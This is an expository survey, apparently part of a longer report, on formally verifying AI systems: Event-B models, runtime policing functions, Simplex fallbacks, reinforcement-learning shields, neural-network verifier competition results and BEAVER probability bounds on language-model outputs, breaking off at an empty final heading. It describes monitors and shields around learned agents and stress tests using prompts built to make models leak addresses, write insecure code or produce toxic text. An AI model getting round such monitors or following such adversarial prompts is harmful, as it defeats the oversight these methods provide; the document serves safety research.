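Rule-based AI is easier to model because an engineer can copy its rules into the model, whereas a trained network has no comparable list of rules. *Formal specification and verification of rule-based artificial intelligence systems using Event-B*, a 2025 preprint, models how SmartAir, a fan controller, monitors conditions, activates rules and carries out actions. The aim is to exclude conflicting rules, redundant rules and livelocks, in which rules keep firing without making progress. A livelock could arise if one rule sped up the fan whenever the room was warm and another slowed it whenever the fan was loud. The preprint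 encodes the required properties as invariants and theorems, and reports that Rodin generated and discharged the proof obligations automatically. SmartAir has no learned part, so the model makes no assumptions about one.

### Checking a classifier against itself

For many learned components, nobody can write down what the correct output is. For example, no formula defines which photographs show a stop sign. *Policing Functions for Machine Learning Systems* (2018), by Hoang, Sato and colleagues, instead relates outputs to each other. A classifier should give the same answer before and after a photograph of a road sign is sharpened, because sharpening should not change which sign it shows.

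Rules like this are metamorphic relations. Each is a pair (m, n), in which *m* relates two inputs and *n* relates the outputs they should produce. Let *s* be the set of correct input-output pairs, which nobody can list, and *p* the set of pairs that the program actually produces. The model has one axiom about each relation:

```
(i₁,o₁) ∈ s  ∧  (i₂,o₂) ∈ s  ∧  (i₁,i₂) ∈ m   ⇒   (o₁,o₂) ∈ n
```

For road signs, *m* links a photograph to its sharpened version and *n* is equality. While the system is running, a policing function creates an altered version of each input, sends it to the classifier along with the original, and compares the two outputs. This check needs no access to the network's weights, unlike a proof about the function the network computes.

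In Event-B, the abstract machine has a `normal` event for ordinary outputs and an `error` event for detected mistakes. The refinement replaces an error condition that no program could test with one that a program can:

```
abstract error    any i, o, E where
                     (i,o) ∈ E,  E ⊆ p,  and some pair in E is not in s

refined error     any i, o, i₂, o₂ where
                     (i,o) ∈ p,  (i₂,o₂) ∈ p,  (i,i₂) ∈ m,  (o,o₂) ∉ n
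                  witness   E = {(i,o), (i₂,o₂)}
```

The main obligation is guard strengthening, which requires that at least one of the two pairs be wrong whenever the refined event can occur. If both were correct, the axiom would put (o,o₂) in *n*, which contradicts the refined event's guard.

The proof establishes that one answer is wrong, but not which one. If the classifier reads "stop" in the original photograph and "give way" in the sharpened one, the policing function can raise an alarm, but it can't determine which sign the car should obey. The proof also doesn't cover errors that raise no alarm. A classifier that misreads both versions in the same way passes the check, and in the model the `normal` event can occur for wrong outputs as well as right ones.

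The alarms are only as reliable as the axiom. If sharpening a blurred photograph distorts a digit on a speed-limit sign, two different readings may both be reasonable. Choosing *n* would be harder still for language-model agents, because two replies to a reworded complaint can differ and both be acceptable. A shop would have to compare something narrower, such as the recipient of the refund.

Hoang and colleagues modelled a sign classifier and a program that finds shortest paths. They describe the work as theoretical, and had not yet tested it on standard image datasets or measured whether the extra call to the classifier would be fast enough.

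### A black-box driver with a fallback

The Simplex architecture gives a car a safe way to respond after an alarm. It combines an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple baseline controller that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the car's state and switches to the baseline controller before the car reaches a state in which the baseline could not keep it safe.

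Kobayashi and colleagues modelled such a system in Event-B for a car that has to change lanes and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. They used responsibility-sensitive safety, an approach that pairs a condition on the traffic with a prescribed response, such as comfortable braking, and proves that the response keeps the condition true. For the final stop, the condition is that the car has enough room to brake:

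```
distance to target  ≥  speed² / (2 × comfortable braking rate)
```

The abstract machine has a single driving event, which may produce any new position and speed that keep this condition true. The first refinement introduces the two controllers and the switching rule. The second specifies that the baseline controller cruises for a calculated time and then brakes.

Under the switching rule, the AI keeps control only if the braking condition would still hold after two more control cycles at full acceleration. For example, a car might have a comfortable braking rate and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, with one-second control cycles. At 10 metres per second, two cycles at full acceleration would carry it 24 metres and bring it to 14 metres per second, from which it needs 49 metres to stop. The AI therefore keeps control with 73 metres or more to go. With 60 metres left,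 the AI controls the car for one more cycle before the baseline controller takes over. Even at full acceleration during that cycle, the car ends up 49 metres from the target and needs 36 to stop, so the baseline controller can cruise for 13 metres and then brake.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the switching rule by trying to discharge the proof obligation that the AI's moves preserve the condition. They worked out from the attempt what the decision module had to check.

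The proof also relies on restrictions that the event's guard places on the AI. The car's new speed and position must be physically reachable, and its speed must stay within the legal limit. The braking condition doesn't imply the speed limit, since a car far from its target can exceed the limit and still have room to stop. The model therefore assumes that the AI keeps to the limit, and a real car would need a separate speed limiter to enforce it.

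Other assumptions concern the road. In the lane-change model, the safe gap behind another car is the difference between two stopping distances:

```
gap  ≥  max(0,  own speed² / (2 × comfortable rate)  −  other's speed² / (2 × emergency rate))
```

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with rates of 4 and 8, the gap is 50 − 25 = 25 metres. The formula allows for the car in front to make an emergency stop. In the Event-B model, however, that car always drives at constant speed, and the proof uses this to show that the gap cannot shrink while the baseline controller is driving. The model also assumes exact knowledge of every position. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding safety margins for sensor errors but do not model them.

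Kobayashi and colleagues had to discharge every proof obligation by hand because the model uses real numbers, which standard Event-B lacks, and Rodin's automatic provers worked poorly with the extension that adds them. They do not say how many obligations there were.

Their machines also step from one control cycle to the next without modelling the motion in between. Hybrid Event-B models this motion by alternating ordinary events with "pliant" ones, during which variables change continuously, often according to differential equations (Banach, 2024, *Autonomous System Safety Properties with Multi-Machine Hybrid Event-B*). Invariants must hold throughout the motion. Refinement must also preserve real time, so a detailed event happens at the same moment as its abstract counterpart.

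Banach uses the method to model an emergency team of one controller, two drones and three responders. Each member has its own machine, and the machines share variables through interfaces that also contain the invariants on those variables. This suits systems in which several agents act at once, because a single Event-B machine can represent simultaneous actions only as one event after another. However, the method adds a considerable number of proof obligations about continuous change.

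Simplex depends on having a fallback that is always safe. For refunds, a shop can pass the complaint to a person. An agent halfway through moving a database to a new server may have no safe fallback, because stopping could be as harmful as continuing.

### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

A shield intervenes more selectively than Simplex, leaving the learned agent in control and removing only the unsafe actions from its choices. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a program inevitably takes unsafe actions, especially while exploring.

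An engineer computes a shield by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. An invited talk at the Wolverine workshop (2023) defines the winning region as the states from which the agent can avoid a forbidden state whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leaves the agent in that region.

In a toy example of the calculation, one car follows another at a gap of up to three car lengths, and a gap of zero is a crash. At each step the following car can accelerate (the gap shrinks by one), keep its speed, or brake (the gap grows by one, to a maximum of three). Then the car in front either drives on or brakes, and its braking shrinks the gap by one.

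| Gap | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| 2 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The computation works backwards from the crash. It marks each state in which every action could lead to a crash, then each state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and so on until it finds no more states to mark. Here it marks none, since braking always keeps the car safe. If the brakes could only hold the gap steady, it would mark gap 1, then gap 2, then gap 3, and no shield could guarantee safety.

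Assuming the worst of every other driver can make a car too timid to be useful. A probabilistic shield instead uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. For every state and action, it calculates the highest achievable probability of staying safe for the next *k* steps:

```
safety(state, action)  =  probability of staying safe for k steps,
                          taking this action now and the safest ones afterwards
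```

Suppose the car in front brakes with probability 0.1 at each step. At gap 1, keeping speed has a safety value of 0.9, so a shield with a 10% risk limit would allow it. But 0.9 is the probability of avoiding a crash only if the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. If the agent kept its speed at gap 1 ten times in a row, that probability would fall to about 0.35. A limit on the risk of each action therefore does not keep the risk of a whole journey within the same limit.

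Lecture slides from TU Graz (2023) show a shield that passes only safe actions to the learning agent during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On a slippery tile, the agent slid sideways with probability 0.1. With shields set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it fell into the lava only a few times during training and earned high rewards early. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. The software generated the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the 0.1 in the model was correct by construction, but a model of a real road can't be generated this way.

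*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that applies a probabilistic shield to a car in a realistic driving simulator, acknowledges that the model has to represent the car and its surroundings faithfully and still be small enough to compute with. The model can be smaller because it needs to include only what matters for safety. The thesis also accepts less than full safety so that measures such as emergency braking can be used less intrusively.

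Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel (2024) brought this line of work to the B-Method by checking reinforcement-learning agents and shields in ProB. Their repository, hhu-stups' *Reinforcement Learning B Models*, includes a B model of motorway driving. ProB's graphical interface runs this model together with a simulation that starts a trained agent. The proofs about the Simplex car covered any AI controller that satisfied the guard, whereas the results here depend on the behaviour of the particular trained agent.

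Such simulations estimate rates, such as the share of runs that end in a collision, with some sampling error. If an agent has no collisions in 1,000 independent runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also applies only to traffic like that in the simulation. A proof about the shield would avoid the sampling error but would still depend on a model of the traffic. Combining simulation and proof would also suit the monitors that researchers now put around language-model agents.

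### Effort and assumptions

Researchers choose their own case studies and tend to publish the ones they finish. The published models therefore show that somebody with the right skills can build such a model and complete its proofs, but they are a weaker guide to how much work the next team should expect. Kobayashi and colleagues do not report how many hours their manual proofs took or how many proof obligations they covered, so a car maker could not draw up a budget from their paper.

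The difficulty of the proofs probably depends largely on the kind of mathematics involved. Rodin automatically proved the two obligations about trust, which concern sets of agents and tasks. The driving model needed real numbers, squares and integrals. Most rules for a tool-calling agent concern whole-number amounts of money, lists of recipients and records of approval, so their proofs should be closer in difficulty to the ones about trust.

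More case studies of this sort cannot show how often a model's assumptions hold. Someone has to record traffic to learn how often drivers change speed while another car is merging, and label photographs to learn how often sharpening one changes the correct answer. For the refund agent, someone has to observe agents in use to learn how often they reach the money by some route other than the refund tool.

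## What can be proved about a trained neural network

The driving model with a fallback controller allowed the AI any behaviour that satisfied its guard. For a small network with fixed weights, an engineer can instead prove what the network itself will output. The engineer nearly always asks whether every input in a region *X* makes the network *f* produce an output that satisfies a condition *C*.

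```
for every x ∈ X:   f(x) satisfies C
```

For a network that turns speed and distance into a braking command, *X* might be every input with a speed above 10 metres per second and a distance below 5 metres, and *C* might be "the command is to brake". A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in *X* gives an output that satisfies *C*, or to find a counterexample.

### Bounds and cases

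A network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. The most common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

```
a = ReLU(x),   b = ReLU(−x),   y = a + b,   for x ∈ [−1, 1]
```

The output is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this from the weights. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each neuron's output one layer at a time. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 2. This proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1, because the method treats *a* and *b* as independent, when in fact *a* reaches 1 only if *x* is 1 and *b* reaches 1 only if *x* is −1.

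Splitting the problem on the sign of *x* restores the connection:

```
x ≥ 0:   a = x,   b = 0,     so  y = x  ≤ 1
x ≤ 0:   a = 0,   b = −x,    so  y = −x ≤ 1
```

A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Interval propagation is sound because the real output always lies inside the computed range. A method is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every claim. Interval propagation is incomplete because it can neither prove nor refute the claim that y ≤ 1. For ReLU networks, a method that splits on every neuron and solves the linear problem left in each case is complete.

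The number of cases makes verification difficult. Each neuron is either on or off, so ten neurons can have 1,024 combinations and 300 neurons about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these because a neuron whose input is positive throughout the region needs no split, and some combinations, such as *a* and *b* both being above zero, are impossible. Branch-and-bound verifiers compute bounds first, split only where the bounds are too loose, and stop working on a case once its bounds are tight enough to decide it.

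Better bounds also save splits. Instead of a range, a verifier can give each neuron a straight line that its output never rises above:

```
a ≤ (x + 1)/2,    b ≤ (1 − x)/2,    so  y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1
```

The two *x* terms cancel, which proves the true bound without a split. In deeper networks the lines leave some slack at each layer, so the verifier has to split.

Nobody knows how to build a verifier that is fast on every neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems made by translating logic puzzles into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle fast, which computer scientists have long tried and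 failed to do.

### Aircraft, images and traffic signs

In the best-known test case, from 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turn advisories to avoid collisions. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights and biases. Five inputs describe the aircraft, and the lowest of five outputs determines the advice. Katz and colleagues stated ten properties. Later work by the same group checked four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 checks. The 2017 runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

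In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample shows that the network violates a stated property, but the violation does not necessarily lead to a collision.

The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. This selection from the 2026 benchmarks shows what the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, could settle by proof or counterexample:

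| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
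| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

On the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The share falls to 91% without the tiny sentence classifiers, which account for almost a third of the questions. The result also depends on how hard the benchmarks are, which is chosen by the people who propose them. For the vision transformers, they removed questions that a basic method could answer and most of those with easily found counterexamples.

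The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winning verifier proved or disproved every property tested on it. In some of these tests, only a single pixel could change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed.

Most of the image questions concern local robustness. The region is one photograph with every pixel changed by at most a small amount, and the condition is that the label stays the same. The tools found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 traffic-sign claims, proved none, and left the other nine unsettled. Even a successful proof would cover only small pixel changes to that one photograph, not a different photograph or a sign half hidden by a branch.

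Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for a classifier trained this way on small colour images in ten classes. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, a verifier could prove that the label was correct and that no pixel change of up to 2 parts in 255 would alter it. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

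VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's 2026 specification language, can express properties that compare the same network's outputs on several inputs, such as the requirement that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The policing functions described earlier check such relations for one input at a time while the system runs. If the network is small enough, a verifier could in principle prove such a relation in advance for a whole region of inputs.

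### Errors in the verifiers

A sound method can still give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer the organisers marked incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, most of them on the sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 after a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

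Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but exposing a false proof requires finding a counterexample that the tool missed. A low error count is therefore weaker evidence of a tool's soundness than it looks. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and reports a proof if none of them comes near a violation. It claimed 204 proofs, and the organisers marked only two of its answers as wrong, even though its developer calls the method unsound.

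One benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, which makes false proofs easier to spot. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on this benchmark's 60 questions, and NeuralSAT gave eight. Vibecheck, which finished second overall, had no recorded errors on any benchmark. Its developers built it in two months, largely by prompting Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The absence of recorded errors in a competition doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

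Rounding causes errors of another kind. Verification methods mostly assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step. An output proved to be just below a limit can come out just above it, and a different chip may round differently. The competition organisers now require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If the output satisfies the condition for a violation only to within 0.0001, they accept the answer but don't count it as evidence against another tool's proof. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would guard against bugs in the verifier, though the checked proof could still assume exact arithmetic.

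### From one decision to a whole journey

A proof about a braking network covers one decision, but a car makes thousands, and each changes the situation for the next. Checking a network over a fixed number of steps becomes harder as the number grows. Induction avoids this difficulty, much as it does for an Event-B invariant.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the approach with a toy car that must stay at a positive position *p*. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The controller chooses a speed *v*, which may be negative, at least once every *T* seconds:

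```
invariant         p > 0
permitted choice  any v with  p + T·v > 0
motion            p changes at rate v for at most T seconds
```

No permitted choice can make the position reach zero before the next decision, so the car stays safe for ever. To put a network *f* in charge, the engineer only has to show that it always makes a permitted choice:

```
for every p > 0:   p + T·f(p) > 0
```

This has the standard form, with the invariant as the input region. A single question about the network then covers journeys of any length.

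Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a motorway car with a neural controller, focusing on following another car in a single lane. Their model is more demanding than the lane-change model described earlier, in which the car in front kept a constant speed, because that car may now accelerate, or brake as hard as its brakes allow, at any moment. The model also includes the motion between decisions and allows the controller's reaction time to vary up to a maximum.

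The invariant is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. In the lane-change example, where both cars travel at 20 metres per second, this requires a gap of more than 25 metres. If the controller may take a second to react again, keeping its speed requires more than 45 metres, because the car travels another 20 metres in that second. Accelerating at 4 metres per second squared requires more than 69 metres. These gaps exclude the length of a car. With a gap of 40 metres, the controller must brake.

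Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that a controller obeying these rules never causes a collision. They then refined the controller to match the network, which scores three actions (brake, keep speed or accelerate) and picks the highest-scoring one. They proved this refinement in KeYmaera X too. Checking the main collision proof took about 15 seconds.

In 3.6 hours, a verifier called NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the first network made a forbidden choice. Starting the simulator from points in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking could have prevented all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. In a separate test with an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It had done well in its own training simulator, where the car in front rarely braked hard.

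So they trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made emergency stops common during training. It had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-stop tests. But the verifier, NCubeV, could check starting points that the tests had missed. It found 11,059 regions with forbidden choices, and simulations from those regions led to thousands of crashes.

Neither network passed, although the proof about the rules was sound. When software enforced the same rules, through either a runtime monitor or a shield, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-stop runs. An engineer with a reliable fallback would probably choose this kind of enforcement. Verifying the network itself matters more when there is no obvious fallback, and it also shows where the training went wrong.

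The study also exposed a mismatch between the specification and the simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers the car's target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 on "brake". Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained new networks, because a proof about the specified action would not have applied to the original ones. They also found 221 simulated crashes that even full braking did not prevent, contrary to their proof. The simulator caused these crashes by moving the cars in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

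A proof about a network holds for only one set of weights, unlike a proof based on the arbitrary-choice model. The engineer therefore has to run the verifier again after any further training.

### Replacing a controller approximately

Engineers sometimes replace a conventional controller they trust with a neural network. They would like to show that the network refines the old controller, but exact refinement is too strict because training almost never produces an exact copy. If the old controller outputs 3.20 for some input and the network outputs 3.21, exact refinement fails because the old controller did not allow 3.21 for that input.

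Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, deal with this by adding a precision parameter to their definition of conformance, which they base on refinement. For an old controller *P* and a network *N*, both with inputs *e* and *d*, the basic idea is:

```
exact          N(e, d) = P(e, d)
approximate    |N(e, d) − P(e, d)| ≤ ε      for every e and d in the working range
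```

The example is a Segway robot that has to keep itself upright. Its software has several controllers, and the neural network replaces the one that corrects the robot's angle. The network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output, so the example demonstrates a method but gives little evidence of whether it works for larger networks.

One approach models the software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots whose diagrams have a precise meaning in CSP, a notation for processes that communicate by messages. Each neuron becomes a small process that receives numbers, weights and adds them, applies ReLU and passes on the result. The network fits into the model like any other controller, so engineers can state properties of the complete software. The proof strategy combines Isabelle, a general proof assistant that can reason about the whole model, with Marabou, a verifier built for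 neural networks.

If the old controller computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as many do, current verifiers can readily check the approximate condition. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether an aircraft taxiing controller with 203,000 parameters and four inputs stays within a margin of a linear formula. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and refuting one.

Relaxed refinement gives weaker guarantees than exact refinement. Exact refinements can be chained without loss, but if two successive replacements each deviate by up to ε, the total deviation can reach 2ε. An invariant proved for the old system also doesn't automatically hold for the new one. Suppose engineers have proved that the old controller never lets the robot lean more than 10 degrees. A slightly different motor command changes the lean, which changes the next command, and small differences can grow. To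 show that the new controller keeps the same limit, the engineers need a separate argument that the loop damps these differences, and enough spare margin in the original proof to absorb them.

For a tool-calling agent, approximate refinement makes sense only for quantities. A shop might tolerate a refund that is off by a penny, but no similar tolerance makes sense for the recipient, who is either on the approved list or not.

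### Why this does not yet work for language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has more than 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers. A transformer also repeats much of its computation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, so the verifier must bound more values when the prompt is longer. Verifiers can handle a network as large as VGG-16 when little of the input varies, but an agent's prompt can vary almost without limit.

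The architecture makes things worse. Transformers rely on attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input using weights that themselves depend on the input. Suppose attention gives weight *p* to one word and 1 − *p* to another, and both words carry the value 1:

```
result = p·1 + (1 − p)·1
```

The result is always exactly 1. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 because it treats the two weights as unrelated, each between 0 and 1. The bound is too loose for the same reason as in the ReLU example, but here one split is not enough to fix it. Dividing the range of *p* in half lowers the bound to 1.5, dividing it into four lowers it to 1.25, and no finite number of pieces lowers it to 1. Better methods keep track of simple relations like this one, but attention also multiplies varying quantities together and computes its weights with exponentials. Unlike ReLU,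 neither operation can be divided into a few linear pieces.

The competition's vision transformers show how far exact claims about attention have come. These models have two or three layers, with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) per layer, and classify small images with about 60% accuracy. To make them easier to verify, the designers used fixed numbers to rescale values, instead of the standard step that rescales them according to the current input. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 robustness claims. Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200, but that figure is not yet reliable because the benchmark contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

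Verifiers can handle larger networks that contain transformers if there are very few inputs. Another benchmark consists of image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some built with vision transformers, and only five input numbers vary. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions. Researchers have also begun to work on verifying text models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint on bounding methods intended for large GPT models.

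Text raises a further difficulty because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed slightly. Replacing each of 20 words in a complaint with any of ten alternatives gives 10²⁰ complaints, too many to test individually. The competition's sentence classifiers avoid this by working with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. The designers took sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask for medical advice, and generated variations by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing each sentence's variations and asked whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

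Verification succeeded for 418 boxes and failed for 662. Neither result translates neatly into a statement about language. A box contains points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a person could type. A box can also miss rephrasings that the designers didn't generate. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, while the much larger model that computes the embeddings remains unverified. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems, which seems reasonable as long as nobody assumes that a proof about a box covers every sentence with the same meaning.

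The last problem is that nobody can write down the input region, and faster computers would not solve it. To prove that a model refuses every harmful request, an engineer would have to define the set of harmful requests precisely enough for a verifier to use. The same question about a fatal dose can come from a nurse checking a prescription or from someone in danger, and the difference may appear only in an earlier message or not in the text at all. The output condition is just as hard to define, since a reply can help with something harmful without containing any particular word.

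Narrow claims can be proved when the set of prompts is small. Suppose the shop replaced free-text complaints with a form containing one of 10,000 product codes and a whole-number amount from 1 to 999, giving about 10 million possible prompts. If the model always picked its most likely next token, the shop could run it on all of them and would need no verifier. But language models normally draw their replies at random, so even one prompt can have many possible outputs, some extremely unlikely. The form would also give customers with unusual problems nowhere to explain them, and a few lines of ordinary code could process it without a model.

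## Probability bounds on what a language model will output

Nobody can yet prove that a language model reading free text will always obey a rule. A weaker claim bounds how often the model breaks the rule. For example, the shop might claim that, for complaints like last month's, the model requests more than the order's price in fewer than one case in a thousand. Such a bound holds only for a stated distribution of prompts.

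Chance enters twice, because customers send different complaints and the model draws each reply at random:

```
failure rate  =  average, over prompts from the distribution, of
                 the probability that the reply breaks the rule
```

A program can use a language model's next-token probabilities to calculate bounds on the probability of a given kind of output for a single prompt. Bounding that probability across a distribution of prompts requires sampling prompts and accepting some risk that the sample is unrepresentative.

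### Calculating bounds for one prompt

Each run of a language model's network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are too many possible replies to check them all, but a few likely ones often account for most of the probability.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, take advantage of this. Their verifier builds a tree of partial replies and keeps two totals:

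```
lower bound  =  probability of the finished replies found to satisfy the rule
upper bound  =  1 − probability of the replies found to violate it
```

The bounds start at 0 and 1. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable partial or finished reply it has not yet resolved. If the reply is partial, a forward pass splits it into its possible continuations, and the bounds stay the same. If it is finished, a checking program decides whether it satisfies the rule, which raises the lower bound if it does and reduces the upper bound if it does not. The true probability always lies between the two bounds, so the user can stop at any time.

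In a toy example, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a directory. The rule forbids any reply containing `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or `/etc/passwd`. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and `chmod` 0.05, with 0.08 left for the other options.

| Steps | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
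| 1–3 | Expands the empty reply, `ls` and `ls -la` | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Accepts the finished reply `ls -la` (0.30) | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | Accepts `ls` (0.18) | 0.48 | 1 |
| 6–9 | Expands `echo`, `rm`, `echo ~` and `rm -rf` | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 | Accepts `echo ~` (0.10) | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11–12 | Expands `rm -rf /home`, then rejects it (0.09) | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because every unresolved item has a probability below 0.08, the tolerance chosen for the example. Together these items account for the remaining gap of 0.33.

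Three of the eight forward passes followed `rm` to the end of the reply, which was unnecessary because no later token can remove `rm` from the text. Such a rule is prefix-closed, meaning that if a reply satisfies it, so does every prefix of that reply. Once a prefix breaks the rule, BEAVER can reject all its continuations together, just as a finite trace can prove that an agent broke a safety property. Rejecting `rm` and `chmod` immediately would lower the upper bound to 0.83.

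A rule that the reply must be valid JSON, a common format for tool calls, is not prefix-closed, because half a JSON object is invalid but the model can still complete it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes BEAVER as a method for prefix-closed rules. The current version of BEAVER also accepts other rules, but it can check them only on finished replies.

### What BEAVER found

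Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to make the model break a rule. The privacy rule forbade 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, the code rule forbade patterns on an insecure-code detector's list, and the toxicity rule forbade text that a classifier scored as toxic. Replies could be at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the other tasks.

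A prompt counts as risky if the probability that the reply breaks the rule is above 10%, safe if it is 10% or less, and open if the bounds do not establish either. For each task, the table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order, out of 300.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
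| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A prompt labelled "safe" may still produce insecure code one time in ten, which is a loose standard, but the bounds are not yet tight enough to verify much stricter thresholds. Wadhwa and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B with a tolerance of 0.0001, using an average of about 6,100 forward passes per code prompt. The bounds were still 0.15 apart on average, and 99 of the 300 prompts remained unresolved. Showing a failure rate below one in ten thousand would require bounds more than a thousand times tighter.

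On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. But the sampling method also had to establish its bounds with certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. An ordinary statistical test would have needed far fewer forward passes for the worst prompts. If a prompt's violation rate were 10% or less, two violations in two samples would occur at most 1% of the time. Two samples take at most 64 forward passes, while BEAVER used an average of 511 per toxicity prompt on Llama-3.3-70B. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that an unlucky sample can't make its bounds for a prompt wrong.

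A short reply is enough for a tool call such as "refund order 17, amount 40", but many agents first write a long chain of reasoning, and the number of possible replies grows rapidly with length. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore tested two reasoning models by sampling 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and calculating bounds only for the answer that followed each chain. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a bound calculated after one chain may not hold the next time the agent receives the same complaint.

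### Sampling from a distribution

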